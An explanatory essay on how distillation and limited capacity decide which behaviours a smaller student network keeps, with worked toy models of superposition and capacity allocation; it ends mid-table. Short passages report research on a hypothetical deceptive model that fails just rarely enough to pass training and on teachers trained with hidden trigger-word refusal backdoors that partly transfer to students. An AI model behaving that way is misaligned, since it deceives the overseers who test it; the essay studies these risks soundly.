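# How training loss divides a network's limited capacity, and whether rare high-stakes behaviours are lost first

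## Distillation, average loss and rare high-stakes inputs

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller. Companies distil because large models cost a lot to run, and a much smaller student that answers nearly as well can serve far more people for the same money. A smaller network also has less capacity, meaning fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so it may not be able to learn everything the teacher can do. What it leaves out depends on how training divides that capacity. One worry is that training gives too little capacity to behaviours that matter on very few inputs but are extremely important on those inputs.

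Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. Their networks were classifiers, which output a probability for every possible answer. The student trained on the teacher's full lists of probabilities, or "soft targets", for a set of inputs called the transfer set. These lists also showed which wrong answers the teacher gave higher probabilities. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one made 146 errors after ordinary training, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets.

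There are two common ways to distil a language model, which produces text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In sequence distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In logit distillation, it learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at every token, which requires access to the teacher's logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) mentions DeepSeek-R1, whose developers distilled its reasoning into smaller Qwen and Llama models, and the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, whose smaller models were also trained partly by distillation. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, imitation can now cheaply reproduce most or all of a stronger model's performance. Any problem would come from the part of that performance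 the student fails to reproduce.

Distillation is also one half of iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a person who splits a question into subquestions, hands them to several copies of a fast model and combines the answers. Together, the person and the copies are slower but more capable than the model alone. The model then trains to predict the combined system's answers, and the improved model supplies the copies for the next round. A behaviour lost in one round is therefore missing from every copy in the next, and it returns only if the person supplies it again. Christiano and colleagues note that the choice of training questions determines how the model allocates its capacity, and they leave that choice to the system's designer.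 Their tests used five algorithmic puzzles with a hand-coded procedure in place of the person, so they provide little evidence about rare or dangerous questions.

### The average loss as a sum

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that measures how far the output on an input is from the target. The quantity that falls is an average over all the training inputs. For distillation, Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, writes the goal (here in slightly simpler notation) as

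$$\min_S \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\, d(T(x), S(x)) \,\big]$$

where $T(x)$ and $S(x)$ are the outputs of teacher and student on an input $x$, $d$ measures the difference between them, and $D$ is the distribution of distillation inputs.

Grouping the inputs by the behaviour they call for turns this average into a sum. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, do this for prediction problems in general, with skills that a network either has or lacks. Let $f_i$ be the frequency of behaviour $i$, meaning the share of training inputs on which it matters. Let $g_i$ be its loss gap, the amount by which the loss rises on those inputs if the network lacks the behaviour. Then

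$$L = L_0 + \sum_{i \text{ missing}} f_i \, g_i$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of a network that has every behaviour. The product $f_i g_i$ is the loss contribution of behaviour $i$.

The formula is exact only if each input depends on at most one skill, which Michaud and colleagues assume. Their measurements on Pythia, a series of language models of increasing size, suggest that this assumption usually fails for real text. On most tokens the loss fell at several model sizes, as if several skills each helped a little. When an input depends on several skills, the gap for one skill depends on which others the network already has, and the sum is only approximate.

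Suppose a medical assistant has to warn against a lethal combination of drugs on one input in a million, and that losing this behaviour would raise its loss on those inputs by 5. Suppose it also has a phrasing habit, copied from its teacher, that matters on one input in ten, and that losing this habit would raise its loss on those inputs by 0.001.

| Behaviour | Frequency | Loss gap | Loss contribution |
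|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing habit | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Warning about the drugs | 0.000001 | 5 | 0.000005 |
| Date of a village fair | 0.000001 | 5 | 0.000005 |

If the loss is in nats (natural-logarithm units), a gap of 5 means the model gives the right continuation about 1/150 of the probability it should. For the phrasing habit, the probability is only a tenth of a percent too low. The habit still contributes twenty times as much to the average loss, and the warning would have to come up once in 50,000 inputs to contribute as much. Forgetting the date of the village fair adds the same amount to the loss as forgetting the warning, although the first harms nobody and the second may kill someone. This is because the product doesn't include the stakes of a behaviour, meaning the harm done in use if it fails.

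A student without the warning has an average loss only 0.000005 higher than a student with it, a difference no ordinary evaluation would detect. Wang calls the inference from a preserved score to preserved capabilities the "retention assumption", and argues that it has no logical basis, since two models can reach the same score and fail on different inputs. Wang thinks a headline score can miss refusal boundaries and coverage of rare cases, among other things. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that a student can generalise well while its predictions still differ substantially from the teacher's.

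A student can lack a behaviour because it saw too few examples, even if it had room to learn it. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, every skill takes up the same number of parameters, $C$, so a network with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/C$ skills. Each skill also needs a minimum number of training examples, $\tau$. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses both limits to explain why the benefit of a bigger model depends on how much unique text there is to train on. If $\tau$ were 100, a behaviour with a frequency of one in a million would need 100 million training inputs. A student trained on 10 million would see about ten examples and fail to learn the behaviour, however many parameters it had. More examples would not help a student that has no room left. Leaving the stakes out of the loss is a separate problem, because it affects which behaviours are lost when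 the student cannot learn them all.

### Low stakes, high stakes and catastrophes

Whether a good average is good enough depends on the use. In the essay *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only the average behaviour over long periods then counts, where "long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Mistakes show up in the data, and retraining corrects them before the damage adds up. Formally, the goal is that over $T$ decisions the system's total utility should come within

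$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

of what an aligned model would achieve. Here $\rho$ bounds how much any single decision can change the expected utility, and $k$ is the delay, counted in decisions, before new data reach the deployed model. Spread over all the decisions, the shortfall is of the order of $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$ each, so after a million decisions it is about a thousandth of $\rho k$. If one decision can destroy everything of value, though, $\rho$ is as large as the total at stake and the bound guarantees nothing. Low stakes do not make a system harmless either. Christiano grants that a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that nobody understands.

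Christiano's model of "learning with catastrophes" describes high-stakes settings, where a single failure is too many. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The learner goes through a series of episodes and earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each. During training, an oracle, such as a human inspector, can examine the record of any episode, real or invented, and judge whether it was catastrophic. When the learner is in use, there is no time to consult the oracle. The oracle should call an episode catastrophic only if the learner made a terrible decision in a plausible situation, so failures on absurd inputs don't count.

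Such a learner's performance is measured by the probability of a catastrophe and the reward it collects if none occurs. No amount of reward makes up for a catastrophe, whereas in an average loss enough small improvements can outweigh a rare one. In this model, the learner is compared with the best available policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, which is assumed to exist. For a small student, this would be the best safe policy that fits within its capacity. That policy might be worse at everyday phrasing than the one with the lowest average loss, because it uses some of the capacity for the drug warning.

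In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built an experiment on the same separation, measuring average quality and defining catastrophic failure separately. They observe that most empirical alignment work up to then had aimed at average performance. They also note that people might closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs in training, while a deployed model may produce hundreds of millions. At a failure rate of one in a million, a check of 50,000 outputs has about a one in twenty chance of containing a failure, while use on 200 million inputs would produce about 200 failures. In the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler describes a deceptive model that fails just rarely enough to get through training. A student that has lost a rare behaviour could show the same pattern of failures without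 any intent to deceive.

### The claim in three steps

The worry about distillation comes down to an argument about features, the properties of an input that a network represents and uses:

1. A network of limited capacity gives that capacity to features according to their loss contribution.
2. The stakes are no part of the loss contribution.
3. So a student loses rare high-stakes behaviours first.

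Under this argument, high-stakes behaviours are at risk only to the extent that they are rare in training, and some are not rare. The stakes themselves make no difference, so the date of the village fair should disappear at the same student size as the drug warning if the two need equal capacity.

An experimenter can test the claim about capacity with a dataset whose frequencies and loss gaps are known. The claim gains support if smaller networks drop the behaviours with the smallest product of frequency and loss gap, and if increasing a rare behaviour's loss gap preserves it as well as increasing its frequency does. Two results would count against it: networks of one size dropping different behaviours depending on their random starting weights, or a network keeping a rare behaviour because it shares parameters with a common one. Michaud and colleagues found mixed evidence in a toy problem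 with 500 subtasks. Larger networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, but the pattern was noisier when the number of parameters varied than when the amount of data did, possibly because of the starting weights. The capacity each feature needs also matters, because a feature with a large loss contribution may take up so much that learning several smaller ones instead would reduce the loss more.

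A plain average loss ignores stakes by definition, but an actual training run can take them into account because developers choose the data. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a classifier that would catch injuries in stories, so they selected prompts that were likely to lead to injury. In their initial training set, 10% of the snippets were injurious, compared with 2.4% in the test set that represented ordinary use. They then repeated injurious snippets up to five times in training, which further increased the weight of injuries in the loss. Developers can also account for stakes by giving dangerous errors a larger, capped penalty or by training on failures that an adversary has found. The claim that training ignores stakes is strongest when the distillation inputs are a random sample of everyday use and every input has the same weight.

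One can test the conclusion by training students of several sizes on the same data, with enough examples of each behaviour. The conclusion holds if rare behaviours are lost in smaller students while common ones of similar difficulty remain. It fails where a rare behaviour follows from something common. Hinton and colleagues left every 3 out of a transfer set of handwritten digits, and their student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After they raised one bias term to the value that gave the best test results, it recognised 98.6% of them. The soft targets for the other digits had presumably carried enough information about what a 3 looks like.

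A student can also lose a behaviour for reasons other than limited capacity. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger made of ordinary words, such as "name", "difference" and "many". A Qwen3 teacher with 1.7 billion parameters refused 99% of the triggered requests. A student of the same size, trained on the teacher's written answers to ordinary instructions, refused 3%, and a student with 0.6 billion parameters refused none. The larger student had room for the behaviour, since the teacher was the same size, so the likelier cause is that the text hardly ever showed the trigger at work. When the students were trained to match the teacher's full probabilities, the larger one refused 69% and the smaller one 19%. That difference looks more like an effect of size, but the larger student also shared its base model with the teacher, which earlier work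 had found necessary for the transfer of hidden traits.

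## How a network divides a fixed capacity between features

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent four features, some of which matter more to the loss than others. The layer can't represent all four perfectly. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) derived a general rule for dividing capacity between features to get the lowest average loss, and solved one small model exactly. Their results support only a loose version of the idea that capacity follows loss contribution.

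### Capacity as a share of a dimension

A layer with $D$ neurons turns each input into a list of $D$ numbers, which is a point in $D$-dimensional space. An active feature $i$ moves the point in the direction of its embedding vector $w_i$. At most $D$ of these vectors can be at right angles to one another, so if the layer represents more than $D$ features, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that one active feature is partly read as another.

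Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{|w_i|^4 + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The numerator depends only on $|w_i|$, the length of the feature's own vector. The denominator adds its overlap with every other feature. A feature at right angles to all the others has $C_i = 1$, a whole dimension to itself. Two features that point in opposite directions have capacity 1/2 each, and three features at equal angles in a plane have 2/3 each. A feature whose vector has zero length counts as having no capacity. The network has dropped this feature and behaves as if it did not exist. The capacities of all the features add up to at most $D$.

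Capacity here counts dimensions, not parameters or bits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven quantities that come up in discussions of capacity. It cautions that $C_i$ only describes geometry, so a high value doesn't establish that later layers use the feature. $C_i$ does limit how well a simple readout can work, and a perfect linear readout is possible only when $C_i = 1$ (*Putting a Face to Forgetting*, 2026). If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $C_i$ is also the squared correlation between the feature and the value read back using the network's own embedding vectors. A capacity of 0.78 then means that this readout captures 78% of the feature's variance.

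### The cut-off rule

Let $L(C_1, \dots, C_N)$ be the lowest loss the network can reach with a given split of capacity, once all its other parameters are as good as they can be. The problem is then

$$\min L(C_1, \dots, C_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le C_i \le 1, \quad \sum_i C_i \le D$$

Scherlis and colleagues make two assumptions. More capacity for a feature never raises the loss, and some set of weights can achieve any split that respects the limits. The first assumption means that the best network uses its whole budget. The usual way to find a minimum under a fixed budget is to add a Lagrange multiplier, here $\mu$, which acts as a price per unit of capacity:

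$$L(C_1, \dots, C_N) + \mu \Big( \sum_i C_i - D \Big)$$

The marginal value of a feature is $-\partial L / \partial C_i$, the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gets more capacity. At the minimum, every feature satisfies one of these conditions:

| Capacity | Marginal value |
|---|---|
| $C_i = 0$ (dropped) | at most $\mu$ |
| $0 < C_i < 1$ (shares dimensions) | exactly $\mu$ |
| $C_i = 1$ (has a whole dimension) | at least $\mu$ |

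If two partly represented features had different marginal values, moving a little capacity from the lower to the higher would reduce the loss, so the split could not be the best one. A dropped feature has no capacity left to take away, so its marginal value can stay below the level that partly represented features share. The marginal value of a feature with a whole dimension can stay above that level because the feature can't use any more capacity.

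The budget determines $\mu$. In a smaller network, capacity is scarcer, so $\mu$ is higher and a feature needs a higher marginal value to receive any capacity. The derivation doesn't depend on the formula for $C_i$, so the rule also applies to other measures of capacity, as long as the two assumptions hold.

### Four features in two dimensions

To get actual numbers, Scherlis and colleagues use a model in which the network has to compute

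$$y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its importance. Each of the $D$ neurons squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output is the total of these squares plus a constant. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is the squared error. With $n_i$ for the squared length of $w_i$, and $k$ for the average of $x_i^4$, the expected loss is

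$$L = (k-1)\sum_i (n_i - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The first sum measures how far the network's response to each feature is from the right strength. The second is interference: squaring a weighted sum of two features produces a cross-term that the target doesn't contain. Putting in the definition of capacity splits the interference into one term per feature:

$$L = \sum_i \Big[ (k-1)(n_i - v_i)^2 + 2 n_i^2 \Big( \frac{1}{C_i} - 1 \Big) \Big]$$

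This is convenient, because features now affect one another only through the shared budget. Choosing the best $n_i$ for each capacity gives a marginal value of

$$2 \left( \frac{(k-1)\, v_i}{(k-3)\, C_i + 2} \right)^2$$

The last step is to set this equal to the common level $\mu$. It is easier to work with a rescaled multiplier $\lambda$, where $\mu = 2\lambda^2$. For $k$ above 3,

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3} \cdot \frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

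with negative results replaced by 0 and results above 1 replaced by 1. A feature gets a whole dimension if $v_i > \lambda$, and nothing if $\frac{k-1}{2} v_i < \lambda$.

Now take $k = 9$, two dimensions, and importances of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The formula becomes $C_i = \frac{4 v_i}{3 \lambda} - \frac{1}{3}$. Suppose that the most important feature gets a whole dimension and the least important gets nothing. The middle two then have one dimension between them, so

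$$\frac{4(2+1)}{3\lambda} - \frac{2}{3} = 1$$

and $\lambda = 2.4$. The guess was right, since 4 is above 2.4 and $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ is below it. The common marginal value is $2 \times 2.4^2 = 11.52$.

| Importance | Loss contribution | Marginal value at zero capacity | Marginal value at full capacity | Capacity received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 512 | 32 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 128 | 8 | 0.78 |
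| 1 | 8 | 32 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first feature would still be worth 32 per unit at full capacity, well above 11.52, but it already has a whole dimension. The last feature is worth only 8 per unit even at zero capacity, so it gets none. The two in between start above 11.52 and would fall below it at full capacity, so each gets part of a dimension. With these two sharing the second dimension, the total loss is about 7.9, compared with 10 if the network gave both dimensions to the top two features and dropped the others.

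Repeating the calculation with three dimensions lowers $\lambda$ to 1.2 and gives capacities of 1, 1, 0.78 and 0.22. With one dimension, $\lambda$ rises to 4.8 and the capacities are 0.78, 0.22, 0 and 0. A narrower network therefore loses features from the bottom of the list, but it also represents some of the surviving features less well. In this model, going from two dimensions to one leaves the second feature represented, but with most of its capacity gone.

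Scherlis and colleagues also trained small networks with six features and three neurons, and the learned capacities broadly matched the predictions. The overall pattern held when they replaced squaring with ReLU or GELU, two activation functions common in real networks. It also resembles the pattern in an earlier ReLU toy model from Anthropic, though features in that model share dimensions over a wider range of importances.

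### Kurtosis and the switch to all-or-nothing

$k$ is the kurtosis of a feature, which measures how much of its variation comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose a feature is zero on most inputs and, on the remaining share $p$, takes a value drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero. Its kurtosis is $1.8/p$, so the value of 9 in the example corresponds to a feature active on one input in five.

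In the loss, $k - 1$ multiplies the error in a feature's own strength, while the coefficient on interference stays at 2. Because $k$ rises as features become sparser, dropping a feature adds more to the loss relative to the interference from keeping it, and sharing a dimension starts to give a lower loss than dropping a feature.

The switch happens at 3 because the denominator of the marginal value contains the term $(k-3)\,C_i$. Above 3, the denominator grows as a feature gets more capacity, so each further bit is worth less and it makes sense to spread capacity across features. At exactly 3, the marginal value is $2v_i^2$ however much capacity the feature has. Below 3, each further bit is worth more. At a kurtosis of 2, for instance, the last sliver of a dimension is worth four times as much as the first. Splitting a dimension between two features is then a poor choice, because moving capacity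 from one to the other becomes more worthwhile as more is moved. The $D$ most important features therefore get a whole dimension each and the others get nothing. In the example, the features with importances 4 and 2 would each get a full dimension, while the feature with importance 1 and the last feature would get none.

All the features in this model have the same distribution, so it can't show what happens when one feature is rare and the rest are common. The variance is also fixed at 1, so a feature that is active on one input in a hundred has to take values about ten times as large when it appears. With six features in three dimensions, five of them with an importance of 1, the best network at a kurtosis of 9 drops the sixth feature if its importance is below 0.36. If every feature is active on only one input in a hundred, that threshold falls to about 0.02. But this lower threshold assumes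 that the competing features are just as rare, and a warning about a lethal drug combination has to compete with features that are thousands of times more common.

### Principal components and reverse water-filling

Two older results have the same structure, and both allow the contribution of each feature to vary with its frequency.

A linear autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to $m$ numbers with one linear map and reconstructs it with another. The principal directions of a dataset are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Kunin and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, recall that, by a 1936 theorem of Eckart and Young, the best such network keeps the top $m$ principal directions and discards the rest. Discarding a direction adds the variance along it to the loss. Each unit of capacity given to that direction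 reduces the loss by the same amount, so the marginal value of capacity is constant and allocation is all-or-nothing, as in the quadratic model at a kurtosis of 3.

Suppose the features are independent and perpendicular, and feature $i$ appears on a share $f_i$ of inputs with size $a_i$ and a random sign. Leaving it out adds $a_i^2$ to the loss on the inputs where it appears, so its variance, $f_i a_i^2$, is exactly its frequency times its loss gap. A feature of size 10 on one input in 10,000 has the same variance as a feature of size 0.1 on every input. If a linear network has room for only one of them, its lowest possible loss is the same whichever it keeps, so rarity alone doesn't determine which features it drops.

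Training may not find the best network, though. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) studies autoencoders that use the same weights for compression and reconstruction. It credits the link with principal components to work by Bourlard and Kamp and by Baldi and Hornik in the late 1980s. If the compressed layer is narrow and the starting weights are large enough, training these autoencoders can get stuck on directions along which the data do not vary, wasting capacity that could have gone to useful features. Shi and colleagues similarly caution that the solution to the quadratic model describes an optimum that training may not reach.

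The other result comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how accurately a limited number of bits can describe something. In their textbook treatment, Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, consider several independent normal variables with different variances. The total squared error should be as small as possible for a given number of bits. Spending $R$ bits on a variable with variance $\sigma^2$ leaves an error of $\sigma^2 \, 2^{-2R}$, so each bit cuts the error to a quarter. The marginal value of a bit is therefore proportional to the error that remains, and equal marginal values mean equal remaining errors. The best allocation is

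$$R_i = \max\left(0, \; \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\theta}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is a level that depends on the budget. The method is called reverse water-filling, and $\theta$ is the water level. A variable whose variance lies below it gets no bits at all.

If the loss weights the variables differently, each variance is multiplied by its weight. Squaring the importances from the earlier example gives weighted variances of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25. At a water level of 1, the variables get 2, 1, 0 and 0 bits. If only one bit is available, the water level rises to 4 and the first variable gets that bit. The last variable gets nothing until the total capacity exceeds six bits.

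Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, apply the same reasoning to the knowledge in a language model, and they give frequency its own symbol:

$$\min \sum_i p_i \, \mathcal{D}_i(m_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i \le C$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of a cluster of knowledge, $m_i$ is the number of bits the model allocates to it, $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the avoidable loss that remains on questions about it, and $C$ is the total number of bits available. If each additional bit cuts the remaining loss by a roughly constant factor, the best model reduces the frequency-weighted loss to about the same level on all the more frequent clusters and learns almost nothing about the rest. Pan and colleagues derive this for an ideal model that already knows the true distribution of the data, so the result is a limit on what a trained network could achieve.

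A network therefore doesn't divide its capacity in proportion to frequency times loss. Scherlis and colleagues write that features sharing dimensions get capacity "in proportion to their impact on the loss", but their own formula is less simple. The loss contributions in the worked example are 128, 32, 8 and 2. Strict proportion would split the two dimensions into 1.51, 0.38, 0.09 and 0.02, giving the first feature more than it can use and the last a small amount. The best split is 1, 0.78, 0.22 and 0. In reverse water-filling, a feature with four times the contribution gets just one more bit. In both cases, contribution determines the order in which features get capacity, but a cut-off rule determines how much each one gets.

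The difference matters most for the features with the smallest contributions. A cut-off rule can remove a rare behaviour completely while behaviours with slightly larger contributions survive, whereas strict proportion would make it fainter as the network shrank but never quite remove it. In the worked example, the last feature receives capacity only when its importance is above 0.6, so raising its importance from 0.5 to 0.59 would still leave it with none.

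### What a behaviour costs to keep

The models so far treat every feature as needing the same amount of capacity. In the quadratic model, each feature can use at most one dimension, and Michaud and colleagues likewise assume that each skill takes up the same number of parameters. Real behaviours probably differ a great deal in how much capacity they need. A short fixed rule may take few bits to store, while a style of writing may depend on thousands of small adjustments. A behaviour's priority then depends on its loss contribution per unit of capacity, $f_i g_i / c_i$, where $c_i$ is the capacity that behaviour $i$ needs.

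| Behaviour | Frequency | Loss gap | Loss contribution | Cost in bits | Contribution per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 0.0001 | 5 | 0.0005 | 100 | 0.000005 |
| Common habit | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.0000001 |

The habit lowers the loss twice as much as the rule in total and matters on a thousand times as many inputs, but the rule lowers the loss fifty times as much per bit. With 10,000 bits, a network could store the habit and lower its loss by 0.001, or store a hundred such rules and lower it by 0.05.

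The same comparison applies to the medical assistant, whose drug warning contributed a twentieth as much to the average loss as a phrasing habit. If the warning needs less than a twentieth of the habit's capacity, it reduces the loss more per unit of capacity. A student could then keep the warning and drop the habit, even though the warning is 100,000 times rarer.

Ranking by contribution per bit works well when each behaviour is small compared with the budget. It can fail if a behaviour is useless until the network has stored all of it. Suppose 10,050 bits are left, enough for either the rule or the habit but not both. The habit is now the better choice, because it lowers the loss by twice as much as the rule, and the bits left over after storing the rule would go unused. Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem, and one theory of data mixtures treats language model training as one.

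Pan and colleagues found some evidence that the capacity needed to store a feature affects whether a network learns it. They trained small language models on biographies of invented people. In one version of the data every person appeared equally often, so frequency could not explain why the models learned some properties before others. Models with little capacity did better on properties that varied less from person to person, such as field of study, which take fewer bits to store. This fits the idea that storage size matters but doesn't isolate its effect, because failing to learn such a property also adds less to the loss, and a guess is more likely to be correct. The smallest models got about 7% of employers' cities right while scoring close to zero on other properties, apparently because they output "New York", the correct city in 7% of cases.

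How much capacity a behaviour needs also depends on what else the network has learned. A student that already represents both drugs and the idea of a dangerous interaction may need only a small addition to produce the warning. If it has dropped one of those features, it has to relearn that too, which takes much more capacity. High stakes don't in themselves change how much capacity a behaviour needs. A fixed warning about two named drugs could need little, whereas recognising from an ambiguous message that someone is planning an overdose probably needs much more. If both abilities had the same frequency and loss gap, a shrinking student would probably lose the second one first.

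## How sharing dimensions changes the fate of rare features

An earlier toy model than the quadratic one can show what happens to a rare feature among common ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The networks end with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which greatly reduces the reconstruction error when seldom-active features share a dimension. For a rare feature, this reduction can be so large that its rarity stops mattering. Whether this happens depends on how the feature's direction lies relative to the others and on how many features are active at once.

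### The ReLU toy model

Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of inputs (its frequency, which earlier formulas called $f_i$). When active it takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. The network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The first step compresses the $n$ features into $m$ numbers, and column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. The second step reads the features back along the same directions, adds a bias $b_i$ (a constant that training sets for each feature) and cuts negative results to zero. For a single feature this comes to

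$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big( |w_i|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, x_j + b_i \Big)$$

The sum in the middle is the interference. The loss is the average over inputs of

$$\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The experimenter sets it by hand, as a stand-in for how much the later layers of a real network would depend on the feature. Capacity here again counts dimensions.

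Without the ReLU, the best such network keeps $m$ features and drops the rest, like the linear autoencoders described earlier. The ReLU changes this by setting negative outputs to zero, which is the correct output for an absent feature. Negative interference therefore causes no error when a feature is absent. Two features with opposite directions cause errors in each other's outputs only when both are active, which almost never happens for rare features.

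Elhage and colleagues gave the network 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was active on every input, the five most important features got a dimension each and the other 15 got nothing. As they lowered the frequency of all the features together, the network stored more of them, at first by placing pairs in opposite directions. The less important features started sharing first. As in the quadratic model, a feature can have a whole dimension, share one or get nothing. The cut between kept and dropped features can be sharp. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained the same kind of network to store 32 features in eight dimensions, with each feature active on 5% of inputs and 0.9 times as important as the one before. The network kept 22 features and almost completely dropped the last ten,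 which were each less than a tenth as important as the top feature.

### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues studied the smallest interesting case, in which a network has one dimension for two features. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times the first's, and the frequency of both from 100% down to 1%, and trained ten networks at each setting. They also calculated the loss of three arrangements: storing only the first feature, storing only the second, or storing both in opposite directions. The result is a phase diagram, a map of which arrangement is best at each setting. If both features are always active, the network stores only the more important one. As they become rarer, a region appears where the network stores both, and it widens until it covers most of the map. The borders between regions are abrupt in both the trained networks and the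 calculation.

Both features have the same frequency in that diagram, but the calculation is easy to repeat for unequal ones. Call the features A and B, with frequencies $p_A$ and $p_B$ and importances $I_A$ and $I_B$, and let them occur independently. If the network drops B and always outputs zero for it, the error on an input with B is B's whole value. The square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so

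$$\text{loss from dropping B} \approx \frac{p_B I_B}{3}$$

(A bias that always outputs B's average value does slightly better, but this matters only if B is common.)

Now store B opposite A. The hidden number is $x_A - x_B$, and the two outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_A - x_B)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_B - x_A)$. If only one of the features is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active they partly cancel, and each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such values averages 1/6, which gives

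$$\text{loss from sharing} = \frac{p_A p_B (I_A + I_B)}{6}$$

Sharing has the lower loss when

$$\frac{I_B}{I_A} > \frac{p_A}{2 - p_A}$$

B's own frequency cancels out. If A is active on one input in ten, B is worth keeping once its importance exceeds about 0.053 times A's, whether B appears on one input in a hundred or one in a million. This is because B causes interference only on inputs where it is active, so making B rarer reduces the interference and the benefit of storing B in the same proportion. Even an important B doesn't easily displace A. By the same formula with the letters swapped, a B that occurs once in a million inputs would need about two million times A's importance before dropping A became worthwhile.

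This result is better for rare features than the ranking by loss contribution would suggest, because although B contributes very little to the loss, the network also gives up very little by keeping it.

Here too, training may miss the best arrangement. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case without biases exactly. Most solutions resembled the three arrangements, but when both features were common and important, he also found one in which A and B point the same way, so the network can't tell them apart. For some settings the loss had two minima, and near a border the better one could be much harder to reach from random starting weights.

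Rare features are also slow to train because they seldom appear in a batch of training data. Bal saw this in a control experiment with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. When each feature was active on 1% of inputs, 82% of the features seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, and none did after 8,000. The shorter run had trained too little on each feature, and its result looked just like a capacity limit.

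### False alarms

In $m$ dimensions, at most $2m$ directions can fit without any two pointing partly the same way. If a network represents more than $2m$ features, some of them must therefore interfere positively, and the ReLU doesn't remove positive interference.

Suppose that A and B both have vectors of length 1, and that the overlap $w_A \cdot w_B$ is some positive number $c$. Without biases, the outputs are $x_A + c\,x_B$ for A and $x_B + c\,x_A$ for B. Whenever A is active, the network reports a little of B as well. If B is absent, this is a false alarm. The total loss from storing B is

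$$\frac{c^2 (p_A I_B + p_B I_A)}{3}$$

The first term contains A's frequency and B's importance, because it counts the errors in B's output that A causes. Comparing the total with the loss from dropping B, which is still $p_B I_B / 3$, B is worth storing only if

$$c^2 < \frac{p_B I_B}{p_A I_B + p_B I_A}$$

The right-hand side is always smaller than $p_B / p_A$. If B occurs once in a million inputs and A once in ten, the overlap must be below about 0.003, however important B is. Raising $I_B$ does not help, because it adds weight to the false alarms as well as the missed cases. Shortening B's vector makes the false alarms smaller, but it only about doubles the limit on $c^2$. In this arrangement, rare features are therefore lost first, and a sufficiently rare feature is lost however important it is, unless the network moves it to a direction with less overlap.

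A bias changes the picture again. A's value never exceeds 1, so a false alarm in B's output never exceeds $c$. If the network sets B's bias to $-c$, every false alarm falls to zero or below and the ReLU removes it. In return, the network underestimates B when B really is there: a value above $c$ comes out too low by $c$, and a smaller value disappears. This costs about $p_B I_B (c^2 - \tfrac{2}{3}c^3)$. The disturbance that B causes in A's output adds $p_B I_A c^2/3$. Both terms contain $p_B$, as does the loss from dropping B, so B's frequency cancels once more. B is worth storing if

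$$\frac{I_B}{I_A} > \frac{c^2}{(1-c)^2 (1+2c)}$$

| Overlap $c$ | Without a bias, B's frequency must be at least | With a bias of $-c$, B's importance must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% of A's | 0.01 times A's |
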